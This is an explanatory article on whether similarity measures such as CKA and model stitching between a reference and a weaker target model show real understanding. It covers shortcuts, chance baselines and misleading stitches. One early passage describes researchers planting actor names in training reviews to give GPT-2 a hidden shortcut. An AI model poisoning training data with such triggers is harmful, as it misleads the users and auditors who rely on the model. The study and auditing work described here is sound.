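# Using a stronger model's internals as the yardstick for a weaker model's understanding

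## What does it mean to judge one model by another's internals?

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of intermediate calculations, and anyone with access to the network can record them all. Researchers use these recordings to compare networks. Sometimes they treat the inner workings of a more capable network, the reference model, as the standard for judging a weaker one, the target model. Whether a close match shows that the target has learned the right thing, and not merely how to give right answers, depends on how researchers define similarity and on whether the reference is itself right.

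A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and processes them through several dozen layers, calculations that run one after another, each taking the previous layer's result as its input. At every layer, the model computes a long list of numbers for each token. These numbers are its activations, and the list for a given input at a given layer is the model's representation of that input. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of ways to compare networks, arrange the representations of many inputs in a table with one row per input and one column per neuron, a single unit of the network. A comparison starts with two such tables for the same inputs, one from each model. The tables may have different numbers of columns, and there is no reason to expect the twelfth column of one to correspond to the twelfth column of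 the other, so they can't be meaningfully compared number by number.

Researchers usually get around this in one of four ways. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) scores, from 0 to 1, how similarly two models arrange the same set of inputs. Model stitching joins the early layers of one model to the late layers of another through a small trained map, to test whether the hybrid still works. Probing trains a simple classifier, usually linear, to read a property from a model's activations, and researchers check whether it succeeds in both models. Attribution methods score how much each part of an input, or each internal component, contributed to an output, and researchers check whether the same parts score highly in both models.

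### Why look inside at all

A model can give right answers by following a bad rule. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call such rules shortcuts when they do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, deliberately created a shortcut while training GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to sort film reviews into positive and negative. They planted an actor's name in about 0.3% of the training reviews. One actor always appeared in positive reviews and another always in negative ones. The model was right on 77% of test reviews with the original names. When the planted name matched the review's sentiment, accuracy rose to 97% on positive reviews and 87% on negative ones. When the researchers swapped the two names, accuracy fell to 54% on positive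 reviews and 33% on negative ones.

The classifier would have looked excellent to anyone testing it on data with the same pattern as the training data. Swapping the names exposed the shortcut because the researchers knew which names to swap. Someone without that knowledge has to find the cue first, and one place to look is the model's internals. In the late layers, a few attention heads (components that move information between tokens) picked up the name and pushed the answer towards a label before the model had processed the whole review.

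Medical imaging has cases that nobody planted. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that a fairly small text-only model, trained on question-and-answer pairs without their images, outscored human radiologists and every frontier image-reading system in the comparison on a chest radiology benchmark. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited six medical image datasets for cues that make this possible. It cautions that models may still use the images, but the score can't show whether they did.

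Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, consider a doctor who consults a model about a puzzling patient. A 95% benchmark score is little help to her. She could ask how the model did on similar cases, but which cases are similar depends on the disease, which she doesn't yet know. Only something that persists inside the model from one case to the next could justify trusting it on this one.

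Working out a model's internals from scratch is slow, though, and using a second model as the reference could save some of that work. Tests of robustness usually check whether a network ignores changes to an image that a person would not notice, so the reference is a human. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2022) explicitly replaces the human with another neural network. Nanda and colleagues suggest that regulators might want to know how far an updated model still ignores the changes that the old one ignored.

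Researchers compare models' internals in several other settings. Klabunde and colleagues list evaluations of distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, and studies of how width and depth affect a network. Auditors can also compare a new model with one they already know. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes a version of this called model diffing, which separates the features that a base model and its later version share from those that only one of them has. Auditors are naturally tempted to spend their time on what is new and to accept whatever the known model also contains without checking it. The same temptation arises in scalable oversight, which aims to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot fully check.

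### Three things "the same understanding" can mean

Someone who concludes from a close match between two models' internals that the models understand the same thing could mean that both contain the same information, that both use it, or that in both it tracks the state of the world.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, distinguishes the presence of information from its use. For part of a model to represent a property, its activations must carry information about the property, and the system must use that information to perform its task. Laubrock's experiments show how much presence and use can differ. Laubrock gave six open-weight models statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" and asked whether each was true. Scores are in d′, a measure of sensitivity. A score of 0 is chance, a negative score means that the model tends to rank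 false statements above true ones, and 4.54 was the highest score possible with the data. In the base models, before any training as assistants, probes reached 4.54 every time, but the answers scored only 0.80 for OLMo 2 and −0.88 for Apertus. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, raised the answer scores to 3.36 and 4.54 respectively. Probes on the final versions of both models still scored 4.54.

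Another comparison uses the final Apertus as the reference and its own base version as the target. The two models have identical probe accuracy, but one ranks almost every pair of statements correctly, while the other tends to rank them incorrectly.

Fine-tuning does not always close the gap. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave instruction-tuned models long sequences of unrelated words, produced by a random walk over a hidden grid of words. The models' activations came to mirror the grid. But when a task required using the grid (given some examples, find the word two steps down from this one), the open-weight models did badly, with about 40% accuracy on a small grid, one of the easier settings. Some of them passed 75% when the researchers wrote the grid's coordinates into the prompt, so difficulty with the rule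 cannot explain the whole failure. Lepori and colleagues call such a representation inert. Weak models may be especially prone to this problem. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) finds that small language models' activations carry strong signals for evaluating reasoning even where the text they generate is poor, so a small model can resemble a large one more closely in its activations than in its text.

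Two models can encode and use the same information and still both be wrong. Two classifiers trained on the doctored film reviews, for example, could both encode the actor's name and rely on it. They would lack the right structure, meaning internal variables and computations that track what determines the correct answer and so keep working when conditions change. A shared flaw is a wrong variable, shortcut or false belief that is present in both the reference and the target.

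Laubrock's data contain something close to a natural example. A probe trained on plain statements ("The city of Bokaro is in India") sorted negated ones the wrong way round, with d′ of −1.28 in the base version of OLMo 2 and −1.43 in that of Apertus, two models from different developers. The direction it had found tracked whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the "not". In plain statements, they belong together exactly when the statement is true, so a comparison that used only plain statements would have made both models appear to have a working truth detector.

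Harding's third requirement is that a representation must be able to misrepresent its object. *Representation in large language models* (2025) disputes that this should be a criterion, and objects that tying a representation to one task makes the concept less general. The dispute has limited bearing on judging a target model, because on either view, whether a representation is correct depends on that model and the world, not on a second model.

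### Understanding as a claim about mechanism

Queloz and Beckmann's account combines presence, use and tracking. On their view, a model understands what it is doing in a given case when the case correctly recruits "sound circuitry" and that circuitry controls the output. The circuitry consists of features (directions in activation space that stand for concepts), connections through which one feature strengthens or weakens another, and circuits (groups of components that together carry out a procedure). It is sound to the degree that it mirrors the elements and dependencies of the subject that matter for the task.

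In one experiment, researchers told Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, about a woman thirty weeks pregnant with high blood pressure and severe abdominal pain, and asked it to name one other symptom to check for. It named visual disturbances. Using a tracing method, the researchers found that features for her symptoms activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, which in turn activated features for other signs of the condition. When they suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's leading suggestion changed to decreased appetite, a sign of a rival diagnosis. The suppression is stronger evidence than the tracing because it shows that the preeclampsia features were helping to produce the answer.

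The account is "polyphonic" because language models often have no single mechanism for a task. To add 36 and 59, Claude needs both a pathway that estimates the sum at about 92 and another that computes the last digit, 5. When one group searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small circuit that could perform a task, they found several, with little overlap.

Using a reference model as a yardstick can understate what a target model understands. Queloz and Beckmann describe a "localisation fallacy", in which a researcher finds a circuit that implements a sound method for a task, sees that the circuit is inactive in other cases, and concludes that the model has no sound method for those cases. Marking down a target because it lacks the reference's circuit repeats this mistake across two models. A yardstick can also overstate the target's understanding. A small network trained on Manhattan taxi routes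 made illegal turns when researchers forced it into detours, and they concluded that it was far from having recovered the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and a colleague later found a faithful map in its activations and traced the errors to the mechanism that locates the taxi on that map. A researcher who compared only the maps would have given the network full marks despite these errors.

Much of the evidence for polyphony comes from small models, and Queloz and Beckmann accept that frontier models are too complex to reverse-engineer fully. Readers who dislike saying that machines understand things can replace "understanding" with "right structure in control of the output" without much loss. Queloz and Beckmann would reply that this is the same concept under another name.

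### From agreement to correctness

A good match shows that the target is good only if the target agrees with the reference and the reference is right. A similarity score is evidence only that the two agree.

Even agreement between two models is hard to measure. Nanda and colleagues take an image, search for very different-looking images that the reference network represents almost identically, and check whether the target network also treats them as alike. They tested two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. The pair scored 0.967 on CKA but only about 0.6 on their measure, which also runs from 0 to 1. Klabunde and colleagues warn that models with seemingly similar representations can produce different outputs, and that models with similar outputs can have different representations.

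Replacing the human reference with a network makes it less certain that the reference is right. If a person cannot see a change to an image, that is some reason to think the change should not affect what the image shows. But a network may fail to detect a change either because the change is irrelevant or because the network misses something important. In the second case, a target model that detects the change is penalized even though it is better than the reference in this respect.

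How much, then, should a match raise our confidence in the target? Let "right" mean that the target has the right structure and "agree" that its internals match the reference's on some chosen measure. Bayes' theorem gives:

P(right | agree) = P(agree | right) × P(right) / [P(agree | right) × P(right) + P(agree | wrong) × P(wrong)]

A match with the reference is evidence that the target is right only to the extent that right targets match more often than wrong ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose the target has a 50% chance of being right before the comparison, and right targets match the reference 90% of the time. If wrong targets match only 10% of the time, a match raises the probability that the target is right from 50% to 90%. If wrong targets match 70% of the time because they usually share the reference's shortcut, a match raises it only to 56%.

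A flawed reference can raise the match rate for wrong targets from 10% to 70%. Suppose two models match 90% of the time when both are right or both have the same shortcut, and 10% of the time when only one is right. If the reference is always right, wrong targets match 10% of the time. Now suppose the reference is right whenever the target is, but when the target is wrong, the reference has the same shortcut in three quarters of cases and is right in the rest. Wrong targets then match 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70).

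| P(agree if target is right) | P(agree if target is wrong) | P(right) after a match | P(right) after a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.46 | 0.57 |

When flawed targets share the reference's shortcut and right targets match the reference 90% of the time, a mismatch is more informative than a match, lowering the probability that the target is right from 0.5 to 0.25. This holds only if right targets nearly always resemble the reference, which polyphony gives us reason to doubt. If right targets often have circuitry of their own and match only 60% of the time, while flawed ones share the reference's shortcut, a match counts slightly against the target. Repeating the comparison on more inputs of the same kind doesn't help, because a shortcut that produced the first match will keep producing matches.

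## What does a high CKA score show?

A high CKA score shows that inputs far apart in one model's representations are mostly far apart in the other's too. But the feature that determines the right answer may contribute very little to those distances, so a target model can score close to 1 without having that feature.

### How the score works

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) proposed CKA as a way to find which layers of two networks correspond. CKA matched layers in networks trained from different random starting weights, where earlier measures failed.

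The calculation starts from the two models' tables of activations, X for the reference and Y for the target. The researcher first centres each column, which holds one neuron's activations, by subtracting its average. The linear version of CKA, which most researchers use, is then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖Y′X‖² / (‖X′X‖ × ‖Y′Y‖)

Here Y′ is Y with its rows and columns swapped, and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. Each entry of Y′X is the sum, over all inputs, of one target neuron's activation times one reference neuron's activation. The entry is far from zero when the two activations rise and fall together or move in opposite directions across the inputs. The numerator is the sum of the squares of these entries. The denominator rescales it so that a table compared with itself scores 1.

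Linear CKA can also be calculated by first comparing inputs within each model, which makes the score's behaviour easier to follow. For each pair of inputs, we multiply their two rows together neuron by neuron and add up the products. The sum is high for inputs that the model represents similarly and negative for inputs on opposite sides of the average. These sums form a square table with one row and one column per input, however many neurons the model has. Linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two models' tables, with each table treated as one long list of numbers.

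Rotating a model's activations, multiplying them all by the same constant, or reordering the neurons doesn't change the CKA score. Stretching one direction more than another does, as Kornblith and colleagues intended. They proved that a measure that ignores every reversible linear change can't distinguish between representations once there are at least as many neurons as inputs. They also observed that networks with different random starting points developed similar high-variance directions, the directions along which activations differ most between inputs. They took this as a sign that the amount of variation along a direction carries information.

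Three related measures come up below. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the distance between every pair of inputs in each model and correlates the two lists. Procrustes distance rotates one model's activations to match the other's as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap. Mutual nearest neighbours finds each input's k nearest neighbours in both models and averages the share that the two sets have in common.

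### Scoring 0.99 without the deciding feature

Suppose four inputs cover every combination of two features, a and b, each either +1 or −1, and b alone decides the correct answer. The reference has two neurons and encodes each input as (3a, b). One target encodes only a, so it can do no better than chance. Another target encodes (a, b), which is enough to determine the correct answer.

The columns already average zero. For the target with only feature a, Y′X is (12, 0), Y′Y is 4, and X′X is diagonal with entries 36 and 4, so the score is 144 / (√1312 × 4) = 0.99. For the target with both features, Y′X is diagonal with entries 12 and 4, and Y′Y is diagonal with entries 4 and 4, so the score is 160 / (√1312 × √32) = 0.78.

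The square tables show why. There are only four kinds of pair, so four entries are enough to describe each table:

| Pair of inputs | Reference (3a, b) | Target (a) | Target (a, b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Same a, different b | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Different a, same b | −8 | −1 | 0 |
| Both different | −10 | −1 | −2 |
| **CKA with the reference** | 1 | 0.99 | 0.78 |

The reference's similarity values depend almost entirely on whether two inputs have the same value of *a*. A target that represents only *a* reproduces that pattern nearly perfectly, while a target that gives *a* and *b* equal weight does not. An auditor who accepted any model scoring above 0.9 would pass the first target, which guesses, and fail the second, which can answer. A high score would therefore be evidence against the target's understanding.

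The example works for a wide range of numbers. If the reference encodes (ka, b), the target without b scores higher whenever k is more than about 1.55. If the better target encodes (a, 3b) instead, its score falls to 0.22, although it still has the same information as the reference and a later layer could read b from either model without error.

### Simple features take up more of the variance

In the example, a accounts for nine times as much of the reference's variance as b does. Imbalances of this size occur in trained networks. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to output two unrelated features of a list of 32 binary values. The easy feature was one of the values, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd or even. The networks learned to output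 both perfectly on new inputs. But in the last layer before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%, according to the follow-up paper *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025).

The network still used the hard feature. Pushing the activations along that feature's direction changed the network's answers about the hard feature but not its answers about the easy one. The push could even be smaller than the one needed to change the answers about the easy feature.

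Part of the imbalance comes from the order of learning. Networks learn easy features sooner, and features learned sooner end up with more variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The rest seems to arise because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. For example, it can work out whether exactly one of two values is true through different intermediate steps, each of which leaves a different pattern in the activations. When Lampinen and colleagues counted every such pattern and also trained the hard feature first, the gap disappeared. Features present in 10% of the training data also took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%.

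These imbalances distort comparisons between models. The 2025 paper used RSA to compare networks that had learned both features with networks that had learned only one. The networks with both looked very similar to those with only the easy feature and very different from those with only the hard one. In another comparison, networks that had learned several hard features resembled a network that had learned several easy ones more than they resembled each other.

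That result also casts doubt on a common way of estimating the highest achievable score. Neuroscientists often treat the similarity between two people's brain activity as the maximum for a model of the brain. An auditor might likewise treat the similarity between a reference model and a retrained copy as the maximum for a target model. But if the reference and its copy compute the hard features differently, that maximum will be low, and a target could reach it with the easy features alone.

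The experiments used RSA, but there is similar evidence for CKA. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2021 study in which Frances Ding and colleagues deleted low-variance directions from networks' activations. CKA scores barely changed, even when the deletions significantly reduced the accuracy of probes.

The simplest feature does not always account for the most variance. In image classifiers with residual connections, which carry information around a layer as well as through it, an object's shape accounted for more variance than its colour, although colour was easier to learn. In small networks trained with certain settings, the harder feature accounted for slightly more. Most of these experiments also used artificial tasks, where the researchers knew every feature in advance. Still, they show that a feature's share of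 the variance is a poor guide to how much a model's answers depend on it.

Changing the measure doesn't easily solve the problem. Lampinen and colleagues got similar results with cosine distance, which is less directly tied to variance. A measure that ignored variance altogether would give noise as much weight as the features, and most directions in a network's activations are noise.

### What unrelated models would score

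Two sets of activations with nothing in common don't usually score zero. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the score expected by chance depends on the size of the models.

Suppose we compare two models with d neurons each on n inputs, and all their activations are independent noise with a variance of 1. A neuron from one model will still correlate slightly with a neuron from the other by chance. Their squared covariance averages 1/(n − 1), so the sum over all d² pairs averages d²/(n − 1). After CKA's rescaling, this gives a chance baseline, the score that two unrelated representations would get, of about d/(n + d), or roughly d/n when d is small compared with n. With 4,096 neurons per layer and 1,024 inputs, pure noise would score about 0.8. Real activations vary along far fewer independent directions than there are neurons, so their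 baseline is usually lower, by an amount that differs from model to model.

If researchers compare wider and wider target models with the same reference on the same inputs, CKA scores can rise even though the resemblance does not. This inflation also affects models that really are related. Gröger and colleagues prove that in a simple case with a fixed number of inputs, measured CKA approaches 1 as the models get wider, however weak the true similarity. The chance baseline for mutual nearest neighbours doesn't depend on width. It is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours and n inputs, or just under 1% with ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs.

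Comparing deeper models can also inflate the score. Researchers rarely know in advance which layer of the target to compare with which layer of the reference, so they often try every combination and report the highest score. Two 32-layer models offer 1,024 combinations, and the best of 1,024 chance scores will tend to be higher than the best of four. When Gröger and colleagues simulated models made of pure noise, the best score rose as they increased the number of layers from 2 to 128.

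Their correction uses the models' own activations to find out what chance would produce:

1. Compute the ordinary score.
2. Shuffle the rows of one model's table, so that each input's activations in one model now sit beside a different input's activations in the other. Compute the score again, and repeat this at least 200 times.
3. Find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed.
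4. Report (score − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if the score is below τ.

A raw score of 0.85 would become 0.25 if τ were 0.80 but 0.83 if τ were 0.10, so it can't be interpreted without τ. If the reported figure is the best over all pairs of layers, the researcher has to apply the same shuffle to every layer and search for the best pair again after each shuffle. Correcting each pair separately and then choosing the highest leaves some of the inflation.

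Gröger and colleagues applied this to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim that models' representations converge as the models become more capable. They compared language models with image models on 1,024 images and their accompanying texts, which gave 204 pairs of models. For each measure, they then calculated how strongly the similarity score correlated with the language model's capability. (They calculated the Procrustes figures on a smaller set of models.)

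| Measure | Correlation before correction | Correlation after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours (k = 10) | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that CKA rose with model size largely because of width and depth. A correlation of 0.45 is not negligible, but unbiased CKA, whose formula already removes much of the chance similarity, lost its trend completely. All 204 pairs still scored above chance on both CKA and nearest neighbours, but the correction removed most of the evidence that larger models are more alike in their overall geometry.

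The correction barely reduced agreement about which inputs are neighbours, but it removed agreement about exact distances. A variant of CKA that responds only to inputs very close together gave raw scores near 1, which fell to about zero after correction. More capable models had more neighbours in common, but the distances to those neighbours did not match any better.

Comparing nearest neighbours still doesn't test whether a target has the right features. In the four-input example, each input's nearest neighbour in the reference is the one with the same value of a. The same is true in the target that encodes only a, so that target gets a perfect score of 1 with k = 1. In the target that encodes (a, b), the input that shares a and the input that shares b are equally close, so it scores only 0.5 on average if ties are broken at random.

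### Similar inputs and stray points

Two photographs with similar pixels tend to produce similar activations in almost any network, especially in its early layers, so even two random networks can have a high CKA score. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*. They made two random networks by separately adding heavy random noise to the weights of the same image classifier. On 20 images, the first layers of the two random networks had a CKA of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for a working classifier and a version of it fine-tuned on similar images.

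Cui and colleagues' remedy was to take each model's table of similarities between inputs and subtract the part that the similarity of the raw images could predict. The random pair's score then fell to 0.43 and the working pair's to 0.72, which put them in the expected order.

The shuffling test does not correct for similarity that both models inherit from the images. Shuffling breaks every link between the two tables, including the link that comes from the raw inputs, so this inherited similarity counts as agreement above chance. Gröger and colleagues ran shared inputs through unrelated random networks, and corrected CKA stayed at zero, but their inputs were random numbers, without the groups of look-alike items that real images contain. A careful comparison on real data needs both corrections.

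Davari and colleagues showed in 2022 that CKA can also change a great deal while a network's behaviour hardly changes. They took a small image classifier's activations for 10,000 images and made a copy in which they shifted the activations for one class in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. As they shifted the class further, CKA between the original and the copy dropped to about zero, although a single linear classifier could still sort both sets with over 90% accuracy.

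Moving one image's activations far enough also lowered the CKA score drastically. Davari and colleagues derived a formula for the limit the score approaches, which for a single moved image is roughly proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of images. The limit is about 0.001 for a typical image among 10,000 in a network whose activations vary along about 100 independent directions. Klabunde and colleagues' survey cites this sensitivity as a case where the score changes without a matching change in what the models can do.

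Davari and colleagues then trained a network to alter the CKA between its own layers while keeping its outputs the same. Its accuracy was 85.9% at the start, 85.5% after they made all the layers look alike, and 85.4% after they made them look different. They also made the chart of similarities between layers resemble a Christmas tree or a sword, with accuracy never below 85.3%. The training did not specify how to raise the similarity between layers, but in the case they inspected, the network had done so by moving part of one class away from everything else.

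These experiments compared layers within one network, or a set of activations with an edited copy, not a weaker model with a stronger one. Davari and colleagues say they don't want to cast doubt on CKA in general, since some of the problematic changes may not arise in many applications. They urge particular caution when nobody knows how a model was trained, as with pretrained models downloaded from the internet. An outside auditor often won't know how a model was trained either.

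### What the score justifies

*Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo, Soni and colleagues, 2024) gives good reason to use CKA. The study tested which similarity measures best reflected how similarly 19 image models behaved. The researchers trained a simple classifier on each model's activations and compared the classifiers' decisions and mistakes over 20 datasets. Linear CKA and Procrustes agreed with behaviour most closely. However, the set included untrained models, and both measures were good at separating those from the trained ones, which is easier than distinguishing two competent models of which only one has the right feature. The paper also mentions a 2024 study by Cloos and colleagues, who constructed artificial data to match recordings of brain activity and obtained high CKA scores even when the data did not encode the variables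 the task required. In the ReSi benchmark, none of the more than 20 measures did consistently better than the rest.

A high CKA score is evidence of similar geometry. *No Free Efficiency* (2026), which compares layers within a network, takes high CKA to show that the layers preserve similar geometry, not that one is a copy of the other. If the score between a target and a reference stays high after both corrections, it supports the conclusion that the distinctions behind most of the reference's variance are also prominent in the target, on the inputs tested. These distinctions can affect what a model does. The easy features in Lampinen and colleagues' networks affected the networks' answers, and models that shared those features shared part of their computation. But the score doesn't show whether the target has the features that take up little variance, or whether it uses any of the features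 it has. CKA also has no natural cut-off for a high score. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) points out that CKA's values have no intuitive meaning, so 0.9 does not mean that two models share 90% of anything.

If the raw and corrected scores are both low, the overall arrangement of the inputs differs between the two models. A few outliers may be responsible, so it is worth recomputing the score without the most extreme inputs. The target may still have the same knowledge as the reference. It may have the same features in different proportions, like the target that encoded (a, 3b), or it may compute a hard feature by different steps. Lampinen and colleagues give homomorphic encryption, a technique for calculating with encrypted data without decrypting it, as the extreme case. A system using it could carry out exactly the reference's computation while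 its internal states looked nothing like the reference's.

Auditors can make CKA more informative by choosing inputs that hold every dominant feature fixed while the deciding feature varies. In the four-input example, suppose they keep only the two inputs where a is +1. All the remaining variation in the reference then comes from b. The target that encodes (a, b) now scores 1, while the target that encodes only a has no variation, so its score is undefined. The auditors would probably notice a on their own, because it dominates the activations. Finding suitable inputs is harder, because it takes some idea of what the deciding feature is. If a and b always occur together in the available data, no such inputs exist there.

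## If one model's layers work inside another, do the two know the same things?

CKA doesn't measure how a model uses its activations. Model stitching feeds one model's activations into the remaining layers of another and tests whether the combination still gives correct answers. A working combination doesn't show that the two models know the same things, because researchers have also built working combinations from models that know entirely different things, and even from random numbers.

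### How to stitch two models together

The model that supplies the early layers is the sender, and the one that supplies the late layers is the receiver. Stitching has four steps:

1. Cut both models at a chosen layer, and join the sender's early layers to the receiver's late layers through a small map, usually linear.
2. Freeze everything except the map, so that training can't change either model.
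3. Train the map on labelled examples to make the combined model as accurate as possible.
4. Test the combined model on new examples, and compare its accuracy with that of the unstitched receiver.

Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced model stitching in 2015. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) defines the stitching penalty as the combined model's error minus the receiver's error. If the penalty is zero or less, the sender's early layers work at least as well in the receiver as the receiver's own early layers do.

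Without a map, even two copies of the same network would not fit together if their neurons were in a different order. But the map has to be simple, because if researchers also retrained the receiver's late layers, the combination could do well with almost any sender. Bansal and colleagues used a map that takes weighted sums of the sender's activations, with the same weights at every position in the image. As a check, they stitched in untrained networks, and the penalty was high, especially at later layers.

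Stitching gives the right result on the four-input example, where CKA gave the wrong one. The reference encoded each input as (3a, b), and b alone decided the answer. A linear map can turn (a, b) into (3a, b) by tripling the first number, so the target that encodes both features works perfectly with the reference's late layers. The other target encodes only a, and no map can produce b from a alone, so its combination with those layers does no better than chance. The map can also ignore useless activations by giving them zero weight, whereas appending a thousand random numbers to a representation lowers its CKA score.

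### The case for stitching

Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers from different random starting weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Wherever they cut the networks, stitching added at most about 3 percentage points of error. Stitching networks trained on unlabelled images to networks trained on labelled ones added at most about 5 points. CKA scores for these pairs were inconsistent, ranging from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers in one experiment.

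When the researchers plugged the early layers of a network trained on 25,000 images into one trained on 10,000, the combination outperformed the weaker network. Early layers from wider networks, and from networks trained for longer, also improved weaker networks. CKA could show only that such pairs differed, not which model was better. Bansal and colleagues concluded that successful networks learn similar representations and that more data, size or training produces better versions of them. They also expected stitching to fail between networks with very different internal representations.

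In the same year, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues showed in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* how far CKA and stitching can disagree. They stitched a network to itself and trained the stitching map to lower the CKA score while preserving accuracy. CKA fell below 0.7, but accuracy hardly changed.

### Which model sends and which receives

CKA gives the same score whichever model comes first, but a stitch can work in one direction and fail in the other. Connecting the target's early layers to the reference's late layers tests whether the early layers supply what the late layers need. Reversing the stitch tests whether the target's late layers can use a better representation than the one they normally receive. In the 2021 experiments, wide networks improved narrow ones, but not the other way round.

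Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, explain why a map between two layers can work better in one direction than the other. Layers often discard information, and a map cannot restore what its source layer has discarded. Almudévar and Ortega compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers. The difference between the two directions was most often near zero, but it was large for many pairs.

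Stronger senders don't always help. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) joined small language models to large ones from the same family. The table gives their next-token prediction loss, where lower is better.

| Pair (small, large) | Small alone | Large alone | Small sends to large | Large sends to small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
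| Pythia 70M, 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small, medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

In every pair, the small model did worse with the large model's early layers than with its own. This doesn't directly contradict the 2021 results, because Chen and colleagues trained their maps to reproduce the receiver's activations, not to lower its loss. Yet most of the information survived the mapping. When they mapped the large models' activations into the small models' space and back again, the large models' loss rose by between 1.4% and 13%. (The same kind of map can carry probes from one model to another.)

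### Stitching models that know different things

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, trained models to rely on different cues. They put handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, with one colour for each digit, so that either shape or colour was enough to identify the digit. They trained the receiver on digits with randomly coloured backgrounds, so that it relied on shape, and the sender on plain patches of colour, so that it relied on colour. They then trained and tested the map on images where colour and digit matched. The receiver alone was 97.8% accurate on those images, and the combination was 99.9% accurate. By the usual standard, a model trained without any digits was fully compatible with one that recognised digits by their shape.

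The test images contained digits, so some information about shape might still have passed through the colour network's early layers. The researchers therefore removed the digits. They stitched colour-only senders into receivers trained on greyscale digits, and they trained and tested the map on patches of colour alone. The receivers scored 99.0% on their own task, and the stitched networks classified the colours with 100% accuracy wherever the researchers cut the networks.

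They then chose ten random points, one for each class, and replaced the sender's activations with thousands of noisy copies of each point. The digit receiver again reached full compatibility. The same method worked on a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, except at the earliest layers.

In another test, the researchers joined the early layers of the ImageNet classifier to the late layers of a network that identified ten bird species from recordings of their song. They fed in photographs from ten ImageNet classes and trained the map between the networks so that each class produced a different one of the bird network's ten outputs. They also paired the ImageNet classifier, which relies heavily on texture, with a network trained on photographs altered to force it to rely on shape.

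| Sender | Receiver | Accuracy, earliest cut | Accuracy, latest cut | Receiver alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random clusters | ImageNet | 4.8% | 100% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | Bird song | 15.4% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| ImageNet | Shape-trained | 58.4% | 74.3% | 60.2% |
| Shape-trained | ImageNet | 10.6% | 49.2% | 76.1% |

The bird-song combination beat its receiver only at the last cut, just before the final classification layer. The shape-trained network failed as a sender at every layer, so stitching does not work with every network. Smith and colleagues suggest that it may have failed because it had poor accuracy on its own task and its classes were not well separated.

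The verdict also depends on the standard of comparison. The last column mostly gives each receiver's accuracy on its own task, which is a demanding standard. The exception is the shape-trained network, which did better on ordinary photographs, so the researchers used that figure. The more usual standard is the receiver's accuracy on the data the sender is processing. The bird-song network scored 6.6% on the photographs, so even the earliest cut passed by that standard.

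### Why the map can succeed

A classifier's late layers need only enough information to choose a label. Suppose the sender's activations form ten tight clusters, one per class. If no cluster's centre is a weighted sum of the others, a linear map can send the ten centres to any ten points, including points for which the receiver gives ten different answers. This works whether the clusters came from shape, colour, texture or a random number generator. In image networks, the map has to use the same weights at every position, which may be one reason the random clusters failed at the earliest ImageNet cuts.

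Smith and colleagues tested this explanation by spreading the random clusters out so that they were harder to separate. Accuracy with a digit receiver fell from 99.7% to 96.0%. In another experiment, they stitched a digit classifier to itself and trained the map to be wrong by one, so that an image of a 7 was classified as an 8. This worked well at later layers. The sender's representation of a 7 did not contain the same information as the receiver's representation of an 8, but the map could still turn one into the other.

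In the four-input example, stitching led to the right conclusion because a and b varied independently. If a and b are always equal in the data, a map can send a to (3a, a). The reference's late layers then use the second number as b and give the right answer every time, although the target does not encode b.

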